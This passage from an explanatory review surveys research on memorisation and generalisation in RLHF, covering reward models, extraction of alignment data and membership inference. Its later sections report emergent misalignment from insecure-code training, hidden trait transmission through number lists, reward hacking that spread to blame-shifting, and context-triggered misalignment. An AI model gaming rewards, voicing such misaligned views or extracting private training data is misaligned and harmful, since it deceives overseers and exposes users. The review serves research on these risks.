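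Researchers test reward models and policies separately, because only the policy writes text. Verhoeven and colleagues, whose measure of counterfactual memorisation appeared in the first section, knew of no earlier study of what reward models memorise. Studies of policies go back further and mostly concern privacy.

### Fifty reward models and a map

Verhoeven's team used two public datasets. PRISM contains 57,900 preference pairs from about 1,400 people, who scored chatbots' answers from 1 to 100. The English part of Community Alignment, which the team calls COMMUNITY, contains 137,000 pairs from about 770 people in India and the United States. At each turn, they picked the best of four answers by the same model, so each choice gives three pairs.

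The team trained the 25 reward models for each dataset from Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. They held out all of a person's choices rather than single pairs, so no reward model was tested on someone whose tastes it could have learned in training.

The team's "memorisation map" shows each pair's average probability among models trained on it on the horizontal axis, and among models not trained on it on the vertical axis. Models get pairs in the top right corner right whether or not they have seen them. They get pairs in the bottom right corner right only after training on them, so counterfactual memorisation is close to its maximum there.

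Most pairs lay on the right of the map, with a dense cluster in the top right corner and few pairs near the bottom right. Strongly memorised pairs were therefore rare, but the models did not generalise especially well, predicting only 63 per cent of held-out choices in PRISM and 69 per cent in COMMUNITY. Many pairs probably lie between these two corners, where training on the pair helped noticeably but was not decisive. Some errors are also unavoidable because people disagree, as InstructGPT's contractors often did.

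### Why clear preferences are easier to fit

Verhoeven and colleagues found that, in PRISM, reward models fitted a training pair better the further apart the person had scored the two answers. On held-out pairs, the size of this margin made little difference unless it was extreme. The team calls this a misallocation of memory, since the models memorised pairs with a clear winner but could not recognise equally clear winners in new pairs. This is closer to the opposite of what one might expect, which is that a reward model would learn general rules from the obvious cases and memorise the subtle ones.

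The pattern is well supported, but the team's explanation is less certain. They suggest that a reward model can safely lower its training loss by widening the score gap on easy pairs. However, the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss gives most weight to the pairs the model gets wrong. If the model gives the person's choice a probability of 0.30, the pair's weight in the update is 0.70, but at a probability of 0.95 the weight is only 0.05. For PRISM, the team also added a loss term meant to widen the score gap when the person's ratings were further apart, so some of the effect may come from how the model was trained.

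COMMUNITY had no such term, and the margin mattered even more there. Its annotators gave no scores, so the team estimated the margin from cases where several people had judged the same prompt and answers. A small margin then means that people disagreed. A reward model receives the text but not the annotator's identity, so it cannot fit opposite judgements of the same pair. It would therefore fit the unanimous pairs better regardless of how it allocated its memory.

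### Shortcuts the models learned

To find out which pairs the models memorised, the team labelled every answer with 84 features, such as its length, emotional tone and whether it complied with the request, and added what the datasets recorded about the people and chatbots. They then used a small neural network to predict each pair's position on the map from these features, and a standard attribution method to estimate how much each group of features contributed. The features explained between 38 and 63 per cent of the variation in the two probabilities. Higher numbers in the table mean more influence.

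| Dataset | Group of features | Pairs in the training data | Held-out pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which chatbot wrote each answer | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| PRISM | Strength of the person's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 |
| PRISM | Compliance, refusals, disclaimers and similar | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| COMMUNITY | Strength of preference | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| COMMUNITY | Who the person was | 0.28 | 0.50 |
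| COMMUNITY | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Length and complexity had at least twice as much influence on held-out pairs as on training pairs. The models had learned that people tend to prefer longer answers and applied this rule to new pairs, but they memorised many of the training pairs that broke it. One such exception would be a user preferring two sentences about a tenancy agreement to six paragraphs. A reward model could score that pair correctly after training and still give six paragraphs the higher score for the next agreement. The model would then have learned the user's feedback without changing how the chatbot responds to anyone.

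The models likewise readily gave higher scores to answers that complied with a request, including in new pairs, but had to memorise cases in which the person preferred a refusal. If a larger reward model did the same, it could reward a policy for complying with unsafe requests that its training data did not cover. The three features for sycophancy contributed little overall, and the models did worse on held-out pairs when only the preferred answer accepted the user's framing without question.

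The strongest shortcut for reward models in PRISM was to favour the style of the chatbots that people tended to like. The reward models' ranking of the 21 chatbots closely matched the human ranking, so the shortcut usually works within PRISM. It is much less useful in RLHF, where one policy writes all the answers. It could also encourage reward hacking, because the policy could raise its score by copying a popular chatbot's style without giving better answers.

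In COMMUNITY, the models did markedly worse on held-out pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people were recruited in a second round, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between this group and the others in their English or choice of topics, and conclude that the models memorised this trait through the group's prompts and preferences. Alternatively, this group, about 14 per cent of the total, may have wanted somewhat different answers, and the models may have had too few examples to learn them.

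### Recovering features without naming them first

A list of 84 features can reveal only shortcuts that somebody thought to include. Movva and colleagues proposed a way round this in *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2025), and Verhoeven's team adapted it. For each pair, they subtracted a language model's internal representation of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each difference from a few features, in this case about four of the 32 available. GPT-5 read the pairs in which each feature was strongest and described what set the preferred answers apart. A smaller model labelled further pairs to check the descriptions.

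In PRISM, the features differed clearly between parts of the map.

| Probability when trained on | Probability when held out | Typical preferred answers |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Long, neutral and fully compliant |
| Medium | Medium | Takes a side on a controversial political topic |
| Medium to high | Low | Very short, sometimes a single word |

The bottom row supports the finding about length, because the most strongly memorised pairs were the ones where someone had preferred a very short answer. The middle row probably reflects disagreement between people, which training on text alone could not resolve. The results for COMMUNITY were less clear. All its answers came from one model, so the differences between them were subtler.

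This method needs some caution because Verhoeven's team found it hard to reproduce the features that Movva and colleagues had reported, and many of the team's own features had almost identical descriptions. They got distinct ones only after also training the autoencoder to predict a pair's region of the map. The features also describe the answers in the pairs, and are only indirect evidence of what a reward model does with them. More direct evidence comes from studies that Verhoeven and colleagues cite, in which researchers replaced the reward model with a simple measure of surface features and often lost little performance. A reward model may therefore need little more than shortcuts for much of what RLHF achieves in such tests.

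### How far the reward-model results reach

To study memorisation, the team deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although validation results were best after one, when accuracy was 65 per cent on PRISM and 72 per cent on COMMUNITY. A developer who stops earlier should get less memorisation. However, the team also used LoRA, a form of training that needs less computation and here adjusted weights amounting to only 2 per cent of the model's total. Earlier studies mostly found that LoRA and similar methods memorise less than training all the weights. The extra passes would tend to increase memorisation and LoRA would tend to reduce it, but the experiment does not show which effect is larger.

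Model size also limits the conclusions, which Verhoeven and colleagues do not extend to models with more than 10 billion weights. A check on PRISM with a 3-billion-weight model from the same family gave closely correlated results and slightly more memorisation, but it used ten models per pair instead of 25. Even in the main experiment, each held-out figure is an average over only five models, so the position of any single pair is uncertain. The links between features and memorisation are also correlations. Showing that length causes the error would require changing an answer's length while keeping everything else the same.

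There is some evidence that the problem extends to larger reward models. Verhoeven and colleagues point to the RewardBench 2 test, where reward models did markedly worse after its makers removed prompts resembling common training data. Good scores on familiar prompts can therefore overstate how well a reward model will judge new ones.

### Following examples through each stage of RLHF

A reward model can memorise a preference pair without causing the policy to reproduce the text. Pappu and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this by placing the same examples in different stages of training and checking whether the final model reproduced them.

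Gemini Ultra wrote 6,554 short Python programs about cryptography. In 1,489 of them, the researchers replaced a file path with one that appeared to contain personal information, such as a folder named after an invented person, Megan Collins. They used 100 such paths, each appearing about 15 times. In roughly 3,500 other programs, they picked a random line to test for memorisation. The main policy model was Gemini Nano-1, which has 1.8 billion weights.

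The test gave the model the surrounding code and compared its completion with the missing text. The threshold for a match, edits of at most a tenth of the missing text's length, catches copies with small changes but rejects code that is merely similar. Because models often added extra lines, the team slid the missing text along the completion and took the closest match. They excluded missing text that was very short or that the model could largely copy from the surrounding code.

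To rule out matches that came from skill at Python, the team compared the tested model with a single control model, which had trained on other Python code but none of these programs. An example counted as memorised only if the tested model matched it and the control did not. Retraining the model without each example in turn would have been ideal, but it would have taken thousands of training runs. The table gives the percentages memorised.

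| How the model trained on the examples | Lines of code | Invented file paths |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.6 | 50 |
| Reward model's training data | 0.9 | 0 |
| IPO, Gemma 2B | 18.2 | 0.6 |
| IPO, Gemma 7B | 19.5 | 0.6 |

The second row is a demanding test. The reward model had clearly learned its training data, since it gave high scores to the examples labelled good and low scores to those labelled bad. During reinforcement learning, the policy received the prompts from these same programs, so it could have earned a high score by reproducing the memorised completions, but it almost never did.

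The team then weakened the KL penalty to see whether it was preventing memorisation. With a weight of 0.005, the policy answered every prompt with "#", the sign that begins a comment in Python. Comments made up 40 to 50 per cent of the lines in the programs, and the team had labelled every target line in that set as good. The reward model had probably learned to score comments highly, and "#" is the shortest possible comment. The team repeated the run with a reward model trained only on the file-path examples and again found no memorisation.

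### What stays after fine-tuning

Memorisation from SFT was harder to remove. In a separate experiment, a fine-tuned model had memorised 319 lines, and after reinforcement learning on other data it still reproduced between 43 and 47 per cent of them. The abstract's claim that a majority remains is slightly too strong for these lines but fits most of the results for file paths. The fine-tuned model gave the invented paths in 54.8 per cent of its completions. After reinforcement learning, this was still 54.8 per cent with a KL weight of 0.5, but fell to 46.8 per cent with a weight of 0.1 and 12.6 per cent with a weight of 0.005.

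A strong KL penalty preserves what the fine-tuned model memorised, while a weak one lets reinforcement learning erase more of it. A weak penalty also lets the policy memorise more of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, but this effect was small. Even with the weakest penalty and 70 passes through the prompts, the policy could complete fewer than 0.5 per cent of them from their opening tokens. Raising the learning rate tenfold nearly doubled the memorisation rate after 14 passes.

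These results favour putting private ratings into a reward model rather than into SFT, as Pappu and colleagues suggest. The comparison with IPO is less certain, because the IPO experiments used Gemma models while the RLHF experiments used Gemini Nano-1. The Gemma control was also only pretrained, whereas the Gemini control had extra training on code completion, so some of the 18 to 20 per cent could reflect improved skill at the task. Models trained with IPO also reproduced hardly any of the invented paths, although those trained with SFT had reproduced half of them. Likelihood displacement may also matter, because a preferred answer that loses probability is harder to reproduce. How much direct preference methods leak probably depends a good deal on the preference pairs.

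The experiments also looked only for memorised targets labelled good, which leaves out the texts most relevant to negative feedback. Direct preference training lowers the probability of the rejected answer, so a model should be less likely to repeat a conversation that a user rated badly than one the user liked. This prediction follows from the training loss, and the experiments did not test it.

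Pappu's team repeated parts of the study with Gemini Pro, a much larger model, and with two datasets of ordinary language. Memorisation of reinforcement-learning prompts rose slightly but stayed below 1 per cent, and the model still very rarely reproduced data used to train the reward model. The main findings are therefore not limited to small models or to Python, although the study dates from 2024 and developers now use far longer training procedures.

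### Why a score passes on so little text

Pappu and colleagues explain the gap by calling the reward a "low information signal". As a rough comparison, a choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, while picking out one text to which a model gives probability $p$ takes $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. For the average preferred answer in Ren and Sutherland's experiments, this was about 188 bits at the start of training.

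Many scores together could carry much more, so the number of bits is only part of the explanation. The other part is which texts receive a score. For a prompt $x$, leaving out the KL penalty, reinforcement learning moves the weights in the direction

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,r_\phi(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

In reinforcement learning, the effect of each text $y$ depends on $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, the probability that the policy writes it. Suppose the reward model has memorised the annotator's two-sentence summary, and the policy has a one-in-a-million chance of writing exactly that summary on each attempt. With eight attempts in each of 70 passes, the policy has about a 1 in 1,800 chance of ever writing it. In SFT, the update direction for the same summary $y^*$ is $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*\mid x)$, which is not weighted by the summary's probability, so every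 pass pushes the policy towards every word of it.

The policy could approach the summary gradually if the reward model gave higher scores to texts closer to it. But reward models also give high scores to many other texts, and the policy will usually find an easier one first, as happened with the "#". DPO and IPO, like SFT, train directly on the stored words, so they can teach the policy an answer it would never have written.

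### Near-copies that string matching misses

Pappu's threshold would miss a text that kept the structure of the original but changed most of its details. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) looked for such copies in OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published all its training data, including 939,000 SFT examples.

The researchers gave the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and it wrote both a message and a reply. They collected a million such texts and searched the SFT data for the most similar text to each. To measure similarity, they used an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They counted a score above 0.95 as a match, a threshold they chose by reading examples.

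OLMo generated a multiple-choice question on the value of $12^3 \times 6^4 \div 432$, with five options. The closest training example had the same question but mostly different wrong options. String matching gave a similarity of 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.90, while the embedding score was 0.986. Both solutions also printed exponents as ordinary digits, so that $12^3$ became "(12)3", an error the model is unlikely to have produced independently.

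Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation at least tenfold. That factor can't be applied to Pappu's figures, because the two teams counted different things. A text about an invented tenant might count as memorised by embedding score because it has the same format as a real conversation. It would reveal nothing about the real tenant, but it would show what kind of data the developer had used, which is the commercial risk that concerned Barbero's team.

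The study also had no control model. With 939,000 examples to search, a capable model could produce a close match to one of them without having trained on it. The average best score was 0.892 with the chat markers, but still 0.857 with only a general start-of-text marker. Examples were also more likely to resurface if similar texts had appeared earlier in training, so the question with the misprinted exponents may have come from pretraining. OLMo 2 also trained on 378,000 examples with DPO, but the team searched only for the SFT data, so these results cannot show whether preference pairs resurface in the same way.

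The team then used the generated texts as SFT data for a smaller OLMo model. On most of eight tests, this model scored about as well as one trained on the original data, but it was worse at following precise instructions (50 per cent against 66). The texts were therefore useful for training, but this does not show that they were copies of the original data, because a smaller model can also learn from new text written by a stronger one.

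### Questions that resurface after reinforcement learning

Barbero and colleagues ran a similar test on Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with PPO on mathematics questions. Some of the 100,000 texts it generated reproduced training questions word for word. Many training questions were also more likely after PPO than before, with the probability of some rising from about one in $10^{11}$ to one in $10^{5}$. This was unexpected, because PPO trains the model on its answers and not on the questions.

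Pretraining may explain some of the exact copies, because Open-Reasoner-Zero started from Qwen2.5-7B, which could already complete some MATH500 questions word for word in Wu and colleagues' tests. Pretraining cannot explain why the probabilities of the training questions rose during PPO, but that rise may not all be memorisation. Training on mathematics may make all mathematics questions more likely, and Barbero's team measured only questions from the training data. Comparing these with similar questions the model had not trained on would show how much of the rise was memorisation. The team says that the mechanism is unclear.

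These findings are compatible with Pappu's low rates because Pappu's team measured the share of prompts that a model could complete, whereas Barbero's team searched many freely generated texts for any matches. A model can reproduce a few questions in 100,000 attempts and still fail to complete 99.5 per cent of the prompts it is tested on. Barbero's method also requires control over the markers around a user's message. Closed chatbots add these markers themselves, so an ordinary user would have to find a way to imitate them.

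### Traces that do not appear in the output

A model may retain signs of a training example without reproducing it. Researchers look for these signs with membership inference, a test of whether a particular text was in the training data. They often measure success by AUROC, the chance that the test ranks a random training text above a random text from outside the data. An AUROC of 50 per cent is no better than guessing.

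An unusually low probability could reveal that an answer was rejected in the preference data, just as an unusually high one reveals that a text was used in SFT. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which preference data was vulnerable to membership inference after both DPO and PPO. A model may therefore reveal that it was trained on a private conversation even if it never repeats the conversation.

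Signs that a model was trained on a particular text can be faint. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained simple classifiers to detect training texts from the internal activations of Tülu 3. On conversations from WildChat, the classifier reached an AUROC of only about 60 per cent, so it would often be wrong about whether any one person's chat was in the training data.

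Further training can make signs of memorisation stronger. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) describes ADRA, an attack that uses reinforcement learning to train a model to reconstruct candidate texts. Models learn to do this more easily for texts they have already trained on. When the researchers had deliberately included some AIME problems in a model's post-training data, an improved version of the attack distinguished them from other problems with an AUROC of 85.9 per cent. Tests based only on a model's ordinary output therefore underestimate what its weights contain. However, an attacker must be able to train the model, so the risk is mainly to models with public weights.

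At each layer of the model, Dai and colleagues measured how well a separate classifier could predict the next token of a solution from the model's activations, and how well the model's own output layer could do so from the same activations. They compared the changes for problems in the training data with those for other problems. With more passes of SFT, both measures rose more for the training problems than for the others, which means that the activations held more information about the training solutions and the model made more use of it.

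ADRA mainly changed how the model used information it already had. It made the reference solutions less likely overall, but the fall was smaller for problems in the training data. With the improved version, the difference between the falls at the last layer was 0.18 nats per token on AIME, so a token in a familiar solution kept, on average, about 20 per cent more of its original probability than one in an unfamiliar solution. The attack explicitly rewards reconstruction, so the result may not apply to RLHF, where the reward model scores quality.

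Dai's team therefore also studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward does not depend on the wording of the reference solution. Training changed how the model behaved on the training questions, but tests based on the probability of the reference solutions became no better at identifying those questions. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) reports that attempts to identify the training questions succeed in some settings and fail in others. A search for stored text can therefore find almost nothing even when a training example has changed how the model answers.

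## How far feedback on one kind of prompt spreads to others

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of complaints that its tenancy summaries are too long, and those summaries become shorter. The developer would probably welcome shorter summaries of medical reports too, but not recipes that leave out steps. Researchers test how far such a change spreads by training a model on one set of prompts and testing it on another. Most of the careful comparisons again use puzzles and mathematics, so they provide only indirect evidence about chat.

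### A card game with a changed rule

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an open model that accepts images as well as text. In one task, the model had to combine the values of four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, with the new rule written in the prompt. In the other task, the model had to find a route through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" and then had to answer with relative ones such as "left" or "slightly right".

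The team first trained the model with some SFT, then continued with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each. In separate tests, they kept the rules the same and changed the pictures, from black suits to red ones and from New York to other cities. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the navigation rows with a changed rule, these are rates for single steps.

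| What changed | Task | Before | More SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Cards, as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Rule | Cards, as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Rule | Navigation, as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Rule | Navigation, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Pictures | Cards | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| Pictures | Navigation | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

Reinforcement learning raised every score, while more SFT lowered them all. The 1.3 per cent score is the strangest, because a model choosing at random among a few permitted directions would do far better. The model was probably still answering with compass directions, rather than having forgotten how to navigate. This is a failure of transfer, but it need not involve verbatim memorisation, which is what Chu and colleagues mean by "memorisation".

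In the card game, reinforcement learning also benefited from repeated checks. After a wrong answer, a checking program returned a message, and the model could try again with the message in its context. Reinforcement learning added 5.99 points to the score under the changed rule with up to ten checks, but only 0.48 with one. It also depended on the earlier SFT. When the team skipped that stage, every run failed because the model produced rambling answers that earned no reward. When they started from a model with too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore its ability to follow a new rule.

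### Instructions that never vary

In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested why SFT fails when the rules change. One of their tasks was Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with prompts that always named the four moves up, down, left and right. The model then solved 98 per cent of puzzles with these prompts, but none when the prompt renamed the moves 1, 2, 3 and 4.

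The team next kept the numbers in the prompt but accepted only the old names as answers, and Qwen succeeded 93 per cent of the time. It could still solve the puzzle but had learned to ignore the line that named the moves, because that line had never varied in training.

Lin and colleagues therefore renamed the moves in each training example, using words drawn at random from a list. They also tried adding worked reasoning to the example answers. The table shows Qwen's success rates in per cent.

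| Training | Original names | Moves renamed as numbers | Larger grid with two boxes | Numbers in the prompt, old names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 93 |
| SFT, answers only, varied names | 91 | 89 | 9 | 0 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 3 |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied names | 100 | 98 | 40 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 69 | 10 | 0 |

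Varying the names almost entirely fixed the problem with renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles, while worked reasoning did. Combining the two methods gave better results than reinforcement learning on every Sokoban test and on nearly every version of the card game.

I find the diagnosis more convincing than the comparison between methods. Reinforcement learning was a weak baseline on the other model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which reached only 43 per cent on its training puzzles. The team chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests. The worked reasoning also came from a model already trained on the task with reinforcement learning.

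If every prompt a developer collects for the tenancy summaries asks for two sentences, and every good answer has two, training doesn't teach the model to follow the number in the request. The model may then write two sentences for a user who asks for ten.

### Longer training and more solutions

Other studies that reported poor transfer from SFT may have stopped training too early. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but only slightly better at programming and science, and it was worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score on GPQA, the graduate science test, had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent, and its score on a programming test from 37.5 to 55.1. Instruction-following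 had also recovered and passed its starting level. Several scores fell before they rose, so how well the training appears to transfer depends on when the model is tested.

Repeating training problems helped, although one might expect it to encourage memorisation. A model trained for eight passes through 2,500 problems scored 59.9 per cent on GPQA, compared with 46.8 per cent for one trained on a single pass through 20,000 problems, with the same number of updates and batch size. Overtraining clearly did damage only when 16 passes were combined with a high learning rate that did not decay.

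Ren and colleagues also trained the model on long solutions to Countdown, a simple arithmetic game. This raised its score on AIME 2024 from 14.7 to 41.7 per cent, although the game contains no competition mathematics. They suggest that the model carried over working habits, such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Weaker models trained on long solutions wrote longer answers but gained little or nothing.

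SFT may also be at a disadvantage because it sees fewer examples. In reinforcement learning, a model typically writes eight solutions to each problem, while the SFT model it is compared with may see only one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and averaged its scores on twelve tests of other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT with one correct solution per problem did worse, but SFT with as many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had found, about 39,000, came close. SFT matched reinforcement learning when the model also imitated about 98,000 wrong solutions. This fits the earlier finding by Yang and colleagues that failed attempts can contain useful steps.

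A language model identified 138 methods in these solutions, most of them rare. Larger datasets included more of the rare methods, and models trained on those datasets used them more often on the other tests. A developer who keeps only one good rewrite for each complaint may lose some transfer in the same way, though this experiment did not test rewrites of chat.

Some of what Hou and colleagues count as reasoning is probably answer formatting. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, Qwen scored 9.2 per cent before training, 45.7 after reinforcement learning and 1.1 after SFT on solutions from a larger model. Guessing would score about 10, so the 1.1 most likely means that the scoring program could not find the model's answers. The experiment does show that SFT on the right texts can pass on most of the benefit of reinforcement learning. But the best SFT datasets consisted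 mostly of solutions by the model that reinforcement learning had produced, so it doesn't show that a developer could have skipped reinforcement learning.

### How far training moves the model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain why the source of the texts matters. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tracked its scores on six unrelated tests. These scores hardly changed when the model learned the new task through reinforcement learning, but fell when it learned through SFT, most steeply after training on mathematics.

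The best predictor of the loss was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured only on prompts from the new task. It explained 71 per cent of the variation in the loss among the language models and 96 per cent in a small image classifier that the team could study more thoroughly. In the classifier, measures of how much the weights had changed explained at most 58 per cent.

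Reinforcement learning tends to keep this divergence small because it works on answers the model already gives. Let $R(x,y)$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\pi_0$ be the original model. Discarding all its wrong answers leaves the distribution

$$q(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)}{\sum_{y'}\pi_0(y'\mid x)\,R(x,y')}.$$

The policy $q$ has the smallest divergence $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(q\,\|\,\pi_0)$ of all policies that give only right answers, equal to minus the logarithm of the original model's chance of being right. Suppose that, of the four answers with probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, the second and third (B and C) are right. Filtering gives B a probability of 0.71 and C 0.29, at a divergence of 1.05. A model that learns to imitate an annotator who always writes C is also always right, but its divergence is 2.30, more than twice as large.

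Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the policy closest to the starting policy $\pi_0$ among those that always earn the reward. The proof assumes idealised conditions that real networks meet only roughly. It also measures closeness by $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, whereas the best predictor of lost skills was $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$. This mismatch may not matter much, because in the image classifier both directions predicted lost skills almost equally well.

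The team also tested Lai and colleagues' claim that negative examples help a model keep its old skills. On the chemistry questions, they compared four methods that differed in where the answers came from and whether training used the wrong ones.

| Method | Who wrote the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model in training | Yes | Mostly kept |
| Reinforcement learning on right answers only | The model in training | No | Mostly kept |
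| SimPO, a relative of DPO | Other sources | Yes | Lost, as with SFT |
| SFT | Other sources | No | Lost |

On-policy data reduced forgetting a great deal, while negative examples had little effect. When the team trained the image classifier by supervised fine-tuning on labels chosen to keep the divergence as small as possible, the classifier forgot even less than it did under reinforcement learning. A rejected answer that a user copied from another chatbot is off-policy, so it is poorly suited to a gentle correction, whichever loss function is used.

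These results concern skills a model loses, and the language models had only 3 billion weights. The results don't show which prompts will bring out a new habit, and a habit can spread widely while a model's test scores stay the same.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Ren and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, with every final answer correct, yet the models became more willing to help with harmful requests. In their reasoning, the models sometimes justified helping on the grounds that the purpose was educational.

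The most studied case of unintended spread started with bad examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning about the flaw. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new requests. It also gave what the team calls misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code, such as recommending harmful or illegal acts, praising Nazi ideology or asserting that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to eight selected questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The same training produced a rate of about 50 per cent in the newer GPT-4.1.

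The team calls this emergent misalignment. Otherwise similar training on secure code did not produce it. Training a model to comply with harmful requests did not produce it either. That model became compliant but not generally hostile, while the models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests. Base models, which have had no post-training, also showed the effect, so it is not merely a by-product of earlier safety training.

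Other narrow datasets can have the same effect. Betley and colleagues asked a model to be evil while it continued lists of numbers, then removed that instruction and trained GPT-4o on the lists, which often contained numbers such as 666. Some of the resulting models gave misaligned answers, mostly when the question had the same layout as the training prompts. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports a stricter test, which used number lists from a model trained on insecure code and removed every list containing a number on a blacklist of numbers with sinister associations. Training on the remaining lists could still make a model misaligned, even though someone checking them for bad examples would have found nothing wrong.

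Researchers disagree about how common emergent misalignment is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports it consistently in only two of twelve open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. In most cases, stopping the training early avoided it while keeping over 90 per cent of the performance on the intended task. Betley and colleagues had concluded the opposite about early stopping from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, whose coding performance was still improving after the misalignment began, but the two findings come from different models and could both be right. Betley and colleagues also cite a study of models with as few as half a billion weights, in which training on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misalignment rates of up to 40 per cent, so size alone cannot explain which models are affected.

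All these models learned by imitation. Reinforcement learning is closer to training on user ratings, because nobody has to write the bad example and the model only has to be rewarded for producing it. In a 2025 paper on reward hacking in production training, researchers at Anthropic reported that a model which learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), using open models and coding tasks whose tests could be tricked.

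Most models in the replication learned to cheat, but their wider misbehaviour varied between models and between repeated runs. Much of it came from a single test in which the model could shift blame onto a colleague. In one setting, training on invented documents about cheating had already made two models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Rewarding the wrong behaviour can therefore affect a model well beyond the rewarded task, but this replication gives no reason to expect that every time.

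### Repairs that hold only in some contexts

Developers who find such behaviour usually try to train it away with good examples. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested this by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The models could then pass the standard questions, but misaligned answers reappeared when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the insecure-code data.

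Mixing the good and bad examples from the start had a similar result. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code. With instructions to fill in a code template, the rate was 22.3 per cent when 20 per cent of the mixture was insecure code and 25.0 per cent when 90 per cent was. Even 5 per cent insecure code had a measurable effect. An earlier study by Wang and colleagues had put the share needed for emergent misalignment at 75 per cent or more, but the threshold evidently depends on the prompt.

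An everyday topic can also act as the cue. Dubiński's team trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained something poisonous. The model then gave misaligned replies 8.7 per cent of the time when told that the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when told that the user was bored on a road trip. No other question in the examples they highlight reached 5 per cent, so the effect is small, but a test without fish-related prompts would have missed it entirely.

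According to Dubiński and colleagues, the Anthropic team also found misalignment that depended on context after applying RLHF to a model that had learned to cheat. This matters for ordinary corrections because developers tend to test them with the same kind of prompt they used to make them. A model that stops flattering people in short chats may therefore pass every test and still flatter them in a long coding session.

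The same concern arises when developers give a chat model tools and let it act. *ClawSafety* (2026) hypothesises that safe behaviour in chat carries over only partly to such agents. In experiments for *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), researchers trained models to imitate either a careful teacher or one that did the tasks while ignoring safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the careful one was considerably harder to imitate on new tasks. The paper's explanation is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. For example, an agent that has learned to ask before deleting a file may not ask before sending a tenant's notice to the landlord.

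Safety sometimes carries over to new kinds of tool. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) set up several defences using 55 tasks about files, then tested them on eight other kinds of tool, including databases and shopping sites. Attacks on the unprotected agents succeeded between 41.0 and 63.4 per cent of the time. One defence, MAGE, cut this to between 15.9 and 33.6 per cent, and the paper's own method did better still in nearly every case. Some of the defences collect examples of safe conduct instead of training the model, so these results are only partial evidence about what a correction to the weights would do. *ClawSafety* also cites a 2026 study by Plaut in which agents' safety training survived later training for helpfulness, though a correction that lasts can evidently still fail to carry over to a new kind of task.

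### Does feedback only select?

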